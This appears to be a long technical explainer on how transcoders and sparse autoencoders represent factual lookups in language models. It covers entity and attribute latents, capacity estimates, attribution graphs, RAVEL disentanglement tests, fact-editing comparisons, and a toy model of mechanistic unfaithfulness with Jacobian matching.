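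A transcoder could copy the layer neuron by neuron with no more latents than the layer has neurons, but the copy would be as dense as the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) that some transcoders do copy individual neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, latents that match a single neuron accounted for over half of all latent activations from about the middle of the network onwards. In the early layers, where models seem to look up names, the share of these latents was near zero.

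### One latent per entity

The Jordan unit from the four-name example can serve as a transcoder latent. Its encoder vector is m + j, where the name vectors m, j, t and d are again orthogonal and of length 1. If its decoder vector is the MLP layer's whole output for Michael Jordan, the transcoder reproduces that output exactly with only one latent active.

A transcoder can use one latent for Michael Jordan however many facts the layer stores about him. His sport, team and draft year are different directions in the same output vector, so one decoder vector can contain them all. But the latent's label would just be "Michael Jordan", and a researcher would still need a probe to find basketball in its decoder vector.

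The match is exact only if the input is always the same. In real text, the words before the name also affect the vector at "Jordan", and the MLP's output changes in many directions as a result. Paulo and colleagues point out that a transcoder with few active latents can respond to these changes in only a few directions. With one active latent, the transcoder's output can only grow or shrink along one line, and any other variation in the MLP's output becomes error.

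### One latent per attribute

On summed name vectors, no latent can respond to exactly the basketball players among the four names, because of the parallelogram constraint. But training only penalizes errors on names that occur in the training text, and crossed names such as Tim Jordan hardly ever do. A latent with encoder vector j + t and no bias shows how little the constraint may then matter:

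| Input | Activation | Correct value for "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 2 | 0 |

The only mistake is on Tim Jordan. If he never appears in the text, this latent lowers the loss as much as a perfect basketball latent would. But it detects the surname Jordan or the first name Tim, so it also fires on every other Tim. Once the text mentions Tim Tebow, a football player, the transcoder needs different weights, such as the encoder vector j + d. That latent is wrong on both crossed names, but this doesn't raise the loss if neither name appears in the text. No choice of weights works if both crossed names belong to real people who play other sports. Such conflicts become more common as more real names share tokens.

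Earlier layers can remove the obstacle by separating the names. Suppose each athlete's code is a random unit vector in Pythia 2.8B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream. If a latent's encoder vector is the sum of 500 basketball players' codes, the latent's input is about 1 for each of these players. For any other athlete, the input is the sum of 500 small random overlaps, which has mean 0 and standard deviation √(500/2560), or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent would misclassify roughly one athlete in eight.

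Better weights could avoid these errors. The codes of 1,500 athletes in 2,560 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some encoder vector gives each athlete exactly the right score. Such a vector may not exist when there are more names than dimensions, and a language model probably represents far more than 2,560 names.

In Pythia, the names are only partly separated even after layer 6, when a probe can already recover the sport. An attribute latent in these layers would therefore respond at least partly to a "basketball" signal that earlier layers had produced. Such a latent would be easy to understand, but much of the lookup would already have happened.

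### Name parts and common groups

A transcoder can also represent what many names have in common. One latent might respond to the surname Jordan, and another to athletes in general. Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent of this kind in GPT-2 small that responds to Polish and similar surnames. These latents can help with facts because the last token of some names gives some information about the athlete's sport, as Google DeepMind notes.

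How much name parts can explain depends on which names occur. If all four combinations in the example were equally common, name parts would be useless. Each token would occur in the name of one basketball player and one other person, so the best prediction from name parts would be 0.5 for everyone, an error of 0.5 each time. If only the two real players occurred, name parts would explain everything, as with the j + t latent. Real text is in between. The error term contains whatever the tokens don't predict, which for Michael Jordan is what distinguishes him from other Michaels and other Jordans.

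In a skip transcoder, the linear term can represent the parts of a name without using any latents, because W_skip(m + j) = W_skip m + W_skip j. The latents then only have to produce the output that depends on the combination of parts.

One transcoder can use several of these arrangements, with a latent for Michael Jordan and shared latents for less famous players. A latent that seems to represent the surname Jordan may then not fire on Michael Jordan. If his own latent already writes his whole output, activating the surname latent too only makes the transcoder less sparse, so training may stop it from firing on him. Researchers call this feature absorption. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with L, which may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. They found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, although their measurements were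 noisy.

### How wide would the transcoder have to be?

Of these arrangements, only the one with a separate latent for each entity could reproduce a whole table from summed names and still have readable parts. The estimate below of what this would require is an order-of-magnitude calculation made for this reference, not a published result.

According to the capacity results of Garcia and colleagues, m neurons can store F facts if md is about F log F, ignoring constants. This means that the layer needs about F log F / d neurons. A transcoder with one latent per fact needs F latents, so the ratio of latents to neurons is

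F ÷ (F log F / d) = d / log F

For d = 2,560 and F = 1,000,000 facts, ln F is 13.8 and the ratio of latents to neurons is about 185. An MLP could store these facts in about 5,400 neurons, while a transcoder would need a million latents.

An entity latent writes all of an entity's facts at once, which divides the ratio by the number of facts per entity. With nine facts per entity, the ratio falls to about 21, and the transcoder needs about 111,000 latents. Google DeepMind found nine facts for Michael Jordan. A model may store more facts about him, and it probably stores far fewer about most people.

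The table of books and authors from the previous section gives a rough check on the missing constants. For 16,384 facts and 256 dimensions, the formula predicts about 26 facts per neuron, and the trained network stored 32.

A layer in a real language model could store more or fewer facts than the estimate. Its vectors are more crowded than random ones, which reduces capacity, and many of its neurons may do something other than store facts. But trained language models have been reported to store 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate a neuron with 5,120 weights could hold about 500 facts with a million possible answers each.

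Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders with between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, while Shabalin and Piotrowski tried widths of up to about a million on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The widest could hold a table of this size, but a transcoder also has to represent everything else the layer does with ordinary text. For one layer of Pythia 2.8B, a million latents would also require about 5 billion weights (2,560 input and 2,560 output weights each), nearly twice as many as the whole language model has.

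Extra width may not produce a stable table of entities either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of each width from different random starting points and counted the latents that closely matched one in another run. They found about 9,800 in a transcoder with 32,000 latents, but only about 22,000 in one with a million. If the additional latents represented entities in order of usefulness, many more of them should recur. However, this experiment used layer 22, which may come well after the model looks up names.

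A narrower transcoder could store more entities than it has latents by representing each entity with a combination of latents, as an MLP does with its neurons. But each latent would then respond to an arbitrary list of names, so the transcoder would be no easier to interpret than the MLP.

### Which entities get a latent?

A transcoder that is too narrow for every entity should represent those that lower the training loss most. Suppose an entity occurs n times in the training data, and without a latent of its own it leaves an error of length r each time. Now add a latent that fires only on this entity. Let its activation be a, and let its decoder vector have length 1 and point in the direction of the error. (Without a fixed length, the transcoder could avoid the sparsity penalty by using tiny activations and long decoder vectors.)

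On each occurrence, the squared error falls from r² to (r − a)², but the sparsity penalty rises by λa. The best activation is a = r − λ/2, which lowers the total loss by

n(r − λ/2)²

as long as r is greater than λ/2. The benefit therefore grows in proportion to how often the entity occurs, and roughly with the square of the length of its unexplained output.

Some made-up numbers, with λ = 1, show how unequal the benefits can be:

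| Possible latent | Occurrences | Length of the error it removes | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1,000 | 3 | 6,250 |
| One obscure basketball player | 10 | 2 | 22.5 |
| What 500 obscure basketball players have in common | 5,000 | 1 | 1,250 |

Michael Jordan's latent is worth almost 280 times as much as the obscure player's. If the transcoder can recognize a group of 500 such players, a shared latent for the group is worth far more than a latent for any one of them, even though it removes less of the error per occurrence. A transcoder of limited width should therefore have latents for famous entities and group latents for the rest. Most of what is specific to the obscure players would stay in the error term. A TopK transcoder has no λ, but the number of occurrences matters in the same way.

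Rare entities also give the transcoder little to learn from. Paulo and colleagues trained their Pythia transcoders on only the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. An athlete whose name appears once per billion tokens would come up about eight times in that text. The language model may have learned his sport from the full text, but the transcoder has only these few examples of how the MLP layer responds to him.

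The argument applies to any input that occurs often enough, not just names. In a toy version on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research, a transcoder imitates a layer that computes absolute values, and some inputs appear more than once in the training data.

Transcoders seem to learn many two-token combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 1,500 two-token phrases from web text and chose the latent that best detected each one. In the text that activated this latent most strongly, it fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons chosen the same way almost never did. "Michael Jordan" is also a two-token phrase, but most athletes' names are probably rarer than the phrases in this sample.

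### Why sparsity isn't the obstacle

The sparsity penalty favors entity latents. One latent for Michael Jordan can replace a surname latent, a first-name latent and several attribute latents, which lowers both L0 and the penalty on activations. Suppose the layer writes nine facts about him, each as a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and every decoder vector also has length 1. Nine attribute latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 9λ. A single entity latent would write the sum of the nine vectors, which has length √9 = 3, so its activation would be 3 and its penalty 3λ.

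The sparsity penalty would push a transcoder of unlimited width towards a separate latent for every entity, even where the model used a more general feature. Limited width pushes it towards shared latents, since three attribute latents could cover the sports of 1,500 athletes if earlier layers had separated the names. Sparsity prevents a transcoder from copying the MLP's dense mechanism but not from storing the same table in another form, although having too few latents or too few examples of rare names can prevent that.

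### A lookup spread over several layers

The calculations so far concern one MLP layer, but Pythia looks up an athlete's sport across five layers. An ordinary per-layer transcoder has to predict the output of its own layer. Layer 2's output for Michael Jordan may mostly help to separate his name from similar ones, and the sport becomes clearer only gradually. A layer 2 latent for him would be easy to interpret from its inputs, because it fires on his name. But its decoder vector would contain an intermediate result that is hard to interpret without the later layers that use it.

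Five such transcoders would also need up to five latents for every entity, and their errors would compound from one layer to the next.

Even then, the latents may not follow the model's steps. The original name vectors are still in the residual stream at layer 5, so a latent there could recognize Michael Jordan directly from m + j, while the neurons in that layer may depend on what layer 2 computed. In the training text, the name always comes with layer 2's response to it, so the transcoder's loss doesn't favor either source.

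A cross-layer transcoder can avoid half-finished states by giving Michael Jordan one latent that reads his name at layer 2 and writes the outputs of all five layers. The usual sparsity penalty is lower for this latent than for separate latents in each layer. It depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so five vectors of length 1 count as √5, or about 2.2, in a single latent, but as 5 in separate latents. A TopK version doesn't penalize the extra decoder vectors at all.

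*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this shortcut on a small network with known weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Without this neuron, the network cannot give the answer.

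The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote out both the intermediate results and the answer. The other four each detected a pair that did not differ and set the matching intermediate result to zero. The CLT had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but kept a separate second step.

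Indirect evidence suggests a similar shift in language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT latents' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up roughly evenly across the network. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams.

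It isn't clear how much of the shift comes from the smaller penalty on extra decoder vectors. A reader who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 reported in a comment that penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately made little difference to how the active latents were spread across layers. Some designs also allow a larger shift. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the latents of all L layers and keeps the L × k with the highest scores, so the number per layer isn't fixed and early layers can have a larger share.

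Merging several layers into one latent is reasonable when the layers all add to the same signal, as one very wide MLP layer would, but misleading when a later layer depends on something new that an earlier one computes. The researchers suggest checking whether the earlier layer writes in a largely different direction from the later one, which would indicate separate steps. Pythia's lookup seems to include both cases. The baseball neuron partly strengthens an existing signal, but experiments that cut the connections between layers suggest that later layers also depend on intermediate results. A single Michael Jordan latent covering layers 2 to 6 would describe the strengthening fairly well but hide the steps that turn his name into something the later layers can look up.

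## What do transcoders do with facts in practice?

Ideally, a transcoder would have one latent for each entity, and that latent would write everything the MLP layers add for the entity. At worst, facts would be scattered across latents with no clear meaning, and the rest would be left in the error term. Researchers have tested parts of both possibilities on real language models, though mostly indirectly. The most detailed analysis of a single fact is an attribution graph for the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball.

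### The Michael Jordan graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. They computed an attribution graph with their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and grouped the important latents by hand into "supernodes" of latents with related roles.

The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through latents for sport in general and for being about to name a sport. These raise the probability of "basketball", but also of "football" and other sports. The other path starts at the name, where a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activates latents for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The Michael Jordan latents also have direct edges to the answer, which represent effects that pass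 through attention heads without another MLP layer, much as attention heads in Pythia read the sport from the last token of the name.

The researchers checked the graph by suppressing whole supernodes in the model. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball supernode also had a large effect.

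So a person can follow the path from the name to basketball to the answer. The lookup itself, at the token "Jordan", is much less tidy. The supernode there combines:

- latents that respond to "Michael"
- a layer 1 latent that already recognizes the token pair "Michael Jordan"
- latents for other celebrities
- latents that respond to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy"

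Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the information about Jordan at this position, and that this was also observed in the athlete study.

The CLT apparently uses several of the possible arrangements at once: latents for parts of the name, a latent for the entity itself, and latents shared with other people. The layer 1 latent is the closest known counterpart to the Jordan unit in the four-name example. It recognizes the full name at the first layer where an MLP could, since this model has no MLP in layer 0.

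It is unclear how much this latent contributes to the answer, because the researchers suppressed the whole supernode and did not publish separate effects for its members. The latent for the name might be nearly sufficient, or the answer might depend on the celebrity and "synergy" latents too. The researchers also included latents with several meanings as long as one was relevant to the prompt, so the label "Michael Jordan" makes this part of the graph look cleaner than it is.

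The case study also doesn't report what share of the influence came from error nodes. The largest CLT for this model had an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on ordinary text. When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers with it without adding the errors back, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. Neither figure is specific to facts. Michael Jordan is also close to a best case, because he appears so often in text.

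### Smaller tables and better-known pairs

Transcoders can represent some lookup tables clearly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its CLT uses latents that respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features. They activate other latents for sums ending in 5. But there are only 55 pairs of final digits, ignoring order, and each pair is common. A CLT with 30 million latents has room for all of them and plenty of examples to learn from, which isn't true of people's names.

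Even these latents were easy to mislabel. From text examples alone, the researchers thought a "6 + 9" latent detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. They found the mistake by plotting the latent's activation for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The same mistake with facts would be to label a latent "basketball" when it responds to only one basketball player.

The graph for a prompt can depend heavily on the type of transcoder, as with the capital-city prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced this path to latents in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Both tools found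 readable latents for Copenhagen, but their graphs differed on how the model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark.

Latents can also show whether a model recognizes a name. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known entities suppress latents that represent "can't answer". Researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown entities, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin". They needed the comparison because an attribution graph normally includes only active latents, so the graph for Jordan would omit the suppressed ones.

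### Which concepts get their own latent?

The best data on rare concepts come from SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. This left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

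To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. The researchers repeated this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

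Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones almost never did. In between, the chance of having a latent rose along an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the concept's frequency. It reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the largest SAE is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents to have a roughly 50% chance.

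Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

An SAE's output can include information that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, latents for "basketball player" and "Chicago" could supply much of what a model has stored about a minor Chicago Bulls player.

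These results concern what the model represents, not how its MLP layers compute it. The researchers also chose only concepts with unambiguous one-word names, which excluded the names that are hardest to look up, those that combine tokens shared with other people's names. The SAEs were trained on text similar to the model's own training text, so if a rare concept lacks a latent, the reason could be either that it seldom appeared in the SAEs' training text or that the model represents it weakly.

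If the rule did carry over to transcoders, most people's names would be too rare to get their own latents in the transcoders that researchers commonly use. A transcoder with 131,072 latents would have about an even chance of having a separate latent for an entity mentioned once in 130,000 tokens. This is an extrapolation that no published work seems to have tested.

### Can latents separate one entity's attributes?

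A very famous athlete's attributes can have their own latents. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active SAE latent in turn and measured how much this lowered the model's score for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

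The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the words of the question or the answer. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so it would have been easy to miss without measuring the latents' effects. The lookup had presumably already happened by the middle layer, so these latents show its result.

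*RAVEL* (2024) systematically tests whether methods can separate an entity's attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone. Researchers run the model on one city, say Tokyo, and copy the values of the supposed "country" features into a run on another, say Paris. If the features contain only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Copying the whole vector fails the test because it changes every attribute. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes this test, found that other methods could generally locate and separate a city's country, continent and language.

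SAE latents have done less well. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four SAEs on the residual stream of that model. For each SAE, they trained a selector to choose which latents to copy. They compared the SAEs with directions learned specifically for this task, using examples of what the model should answer after each swap. At layer 1, when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent, the results were:

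| Features copied | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

The best SAE changed the country almost every time, but it failed to keep the continent in about half the cases. The specially trained directions did much better, so the attributes are separable in the activations even though these SAEs did not separate them. The gap may overstate the SAEs' weakness, because the test used only 40 cities and the same cities appeared in the training and test pairs. With 40 vectors in a 768-dimensional space, the trained directions could partly fit those particular cities.

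Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction, without copying anything from another city. At layer 1, the model still answered 95% of the country and continent prompts correctly with the OpenAI SAE, but almost none with one of the Apollo SAEs. At layer 5, it answered 61% to 90% correctly, depending on the SAE. The error terms therefore probably contained some factual information, although a poor reconstruction can also disrupt a model in other ways.

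The error term can also interfere with the swap. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, leaves it out of the RAVEL test because including it often lowered the separation score by about 0.02, possibly because the error retains some information about the original city. An effect this small doesn't suggest that error terms hold most of the information about an entity's attributes.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct result for transcoders. It applies the RAVEL test, which checks whether an edit can change one chosen attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. With a transcoder for layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, the other attributes stayed the same 94% of the time, but the chosen attribute changed only 1% of the time. An edit with no effect would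 score 100% and 0%, so the 94% is not evidence that the transcoder separates the attributes. Neither an SAE on the same layer's output nor the layer's own neurons did better.

The edit could have failed even if transcoder latents keep attributes separate, because it changed only the MLP output at layer 13, halfway through the model. If earlier layers had already written the city's country into the residual stream, as the Pythia results would suggest, most of that information would have stayed in place. A fairer test would change transcoder latents in all the lookup layers together, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

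### What happens after someone edits a fact?

Another way to find the latents involved in a fact is to change the fact and compare the graphs from before and after. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff*, using Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT with about 426,000 latents. They edited facts with MEMIT, which calculates small changes to the weights of several MLP layers (here, layers 3 to 10) so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. Their main example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

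They built one attribution graph before the edit and one after it, with the same prompt and the same unmodified CLT. For each latent at each token position, they calculated the relative change in activation:

δ = (a_after − a_before) ÷ max(a_after, a_before)

δ is 1 for a latent active only after the edit and −1 for one active only before it. The main ranking multiplies the size of δ by the change in the latent's influence on the answer, which is "Paris" in the old graph and "Rome" in the new one.

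The difficulty is that a single edit changes most of the graph. Across 500 edits, 96.2% of the latents in the new graph were more active than before the edit, including 94.4% that had been inactive. In the old graph, 48.2% of latents became less active, including 27.2% that became inactive. These figures imply that the new graph typically has more than ten times as many active latents as the old one, because the latents active in both make up 5.6% of the new graph and 72.8% of the old.

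To filter out incidental changes, Friedman and Song measured activation changes on prompts that an edit to the Eiffel Tower shouldn't affect. These prompts were about other subjects that originally had the same answer, such as other places in Paris. They set a noise floor at the 99th percentile of these changes and kept only latents that changed by more. This left 14.0% of the new graph on the rising side and 3.2% of the old graph on the falling side.

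The CLT also became much less accurate, but only on the edited fact. In 20 trials with one edit each, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, on the edited prompts and on rephrased versions of them. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. Friedman and Song infer that the error nodes absorb what the CLT can no longer represent.

They also trained the CLT on the edited model, which barely helped. However, they used general Wikipedia text and stopped once the CLT did as well on such text as it had before the edit, which was at the first check, after 100 training steps. This gave the CLT little chance to learn the edited fact, so the attempt doesn't show that a CLT couldn't represent it.

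Next, the researchers tested in the unedited model whether the latents they had found affect the answer. To raise the new answer's score, they set the top 5% of the newly active latents to multiples of their recorded activations. To lower the old answer's score, they set the top 5% of the latents that the edit had made inactive to zero or to negative multiples of their recorded activations. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of latents chosen only for having the most influence in the graph. The numbers below, from 24 edits, are the changes in the answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities), measured relative to the average over all tokens.

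| Test | Circuit-Diff latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no noise floor | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with noise floor | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no noise floor | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with noise floor | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The method is better than the simple ranking at finding latents that produce the new answer, but not at finding those that support the old one. The reported effects are somewhat inflated because the researchers gave each group's result at its best multiplier and range of layers. Changing a single latent rarely moved the answer much, which suggests that the CLT spreads even one fact over many latents.

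Many of those latents were interpretable. In the Eiffel Tower example, the latents that stopped activating included ones for the Louvre in Paris, the events of 1789 and French port cities. The new ones included latents for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes in Rome and Avignon. But the second-ranked new latent had no clear meaning and also ranked near the top in about half of the 25 edits examined, most of them unrelated to Rome. Friedman and Song think it probably reflects MEMIT's intervention rather than any particular fact.

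The comparison reveals more about how the model produces an answer than about how it looks up the fact. Both prompts name the Eiffel Tower, so a latent that responds to the tower could be equally active in both graphs, and the method would miss it. The latents that became inactive were mostly at the last token of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer.

### Does an edited fact behave like a learned one?

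An edited fact resembles a learned one in some ways. MEMIT writes to MLP layers at the subject's name, which is roughly where models seem to look up facts. Latents that the CLT learned from ordinary text about Rome then activate in later layers. This suggests that once the edit has put the new answer into the residual stream, the model processes it at least partly through its normal mechanisms.

But the fall in the replacement score isn't evidence that transcoders fail on facts in general. The CLT was trained to imitate the unedited model, so it would probably do worse after any local change to the MLP weights, even one unrelated to a lookup table. The model's own facts were already in its weights when the CLT was trained, and the CLT could learn the common ones from many examples.

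A closer natural equivalent is a fact that the language model learned but that appeared rarely or never in the CLT's training data. In both cases, the CLT has no latent for the MLP layers' response to that subject, but the edit is probably a harsher test. The MLP output for an obscure basketball player may resemble the output for other basketball players, which shared latents can partly reproduce. MEMIT calculates its change to force a new answer in place of one the model has already learned, and the many newly active latents suggest that the result is unusual compared with the CLT's training data.

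MEMIT has known problems too. Friedman and Song note that knowledge editing can have unwanted side effects and that edited models don't always apply the new fact consistently in longer text. Any side effect would look like part of the fact in the comparison.

### Do facts scatter into unreadable latents and error terms?

The evidence for unreadable latents is only suggestive. The "synergy" latent in the Michael Jordan graph is a clear example, but the same graph contains a latent for his full name. Nobody seems to have measured whether unreadable latents are more common on names than on other text, which matters because transcoders have many unreadable latents anyway. Ye and colleagues could not interpret 23 of 50 random latents from their Gemma transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 latents from a layer 15 transcoder for Pythia-410M and judged 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable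 and 1 uninterpretable. The two groups used different models and criteria, and neither selected latents that respond to names.

The unedited graphs in *Circuit-Diff* give a rough idea of how large a CLT's error terms are for facts that a model learned naturally. After one edit, the replacement score was 0.47 and the completeness score was 0.85. Adding back the typical drops puts the scores before the edit at about 0.77 and 0.91. These are estimates, since the scores and the drops come from separate comparisons in the paper. The replacement estimate suggests that roughly three quarters of the influence on the answer ran through latents alone. In contrast, when Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a harmful request with scrambled capital letters, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

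So factual prompts don't seem to overwhelm a CLT in general. But the scores cover the whole prompt, including easy words such as "is located in the city of", and a small error at the subject's name could still contain the one detail that identifies the answer. The scores also don't measure how the error varies with the subject's fame. The frequency results for SAEs make it likely that a transcoder loses more of what is specific to rare entities. However, there seems to be no published comparison of error terms for rare and famous entities, so the claim that rare facts end up mostly in the error term is untested.

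The athlete dataset would suit such a test. Researchers could rank the players by how often their names occur in the transcoder's training text, then measure the error at the last token of each name. The error might have nothing to do with the player's sport, so they would also need to apply the sport probe to it. Because the probe is linear, its score on an MLP layer's output is, apart from a constant, exactly the sum of its scores on the transcoder's output and on the error. Comparing these scores would show, for each player, how much of the layer's contribution to "basketball" the transcoder had captured.

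## Do a transcoder's fact latents show the model's mechanism?

A transcoder could capture everything that an MLP layer contributes to "basketball" and still compute it differently from the layer. Chris Olah calls this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), and admits that he underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what a vector contains, so a poor choice of latents makes the description awkward but doesn't misrepresent how the model computed anything. A transcoder can misrepresent the computation even if its latents are readable and its errors are small.

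Each transcoder replaces a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where two algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same. But his toy model, which he describes as preliminary, shows that the mechanisms can differ even within one step.

### A latent for an input that the layer never stored

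The layer in the toy model outputs the absolute value of each entry of its input vector x. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the other 0.5. No neuron looks at more than one entry. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the same neurons. (Olah used a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations, so it comes close to counting active latents. With the ordinary penalty, spare latents mostly duplicated others.)

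He then replaced some of the training examples with copies of one input:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

The layer itself did not change, and it still handles the three 1s separately. But the transcoder learned a new latent, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. The dot product p·x is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is 3 for p and rarely close to 3 for other inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent activates at 1 on p and outputs [1, 1, 1, 0, …], the correct answer. It stays at zero when only two of the three entries are large. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, because it activates on one repeated input and outputs the answer for that input. The feature appeared even when copies of p made up only 5% of the data. The ordinary latents for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

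The new latent lowers the transcoder's loss because it replaces three active latents with one. If each active latent adds about 1 to the sparsity penalty, the penalty falls by 2 every time p appears. This reduction would be too rare to matter if p weren't repeated, and it wouldn't exist without a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

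### Jacobian matching

The transcoder and the layer agree on p itself but not on how the output changes near it. Suppose x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9. The layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.9, so it writes 0.9 for all three (assuming that the ordinary latents stay silent near p). The Jacobian, which contains the rate of change of every output with every input, makes this difference visible:

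| Input that changes | Layer: change in y₁, y₂, y₃ | Transcoder: change in y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the output error on p is zero. If λ changes but the latent still writes the right answer on p, the penalty is 9λ² − 6λ + 3, which never falls below 2. It can't reach zero because one latent can only move the output along one line, while the layer can move it in three directions.

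Full Jacobians would take a great deal of compute in a language model, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results. Averaged over many random vectors, the resulting penalty matches the full-Jacobian penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the latents for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

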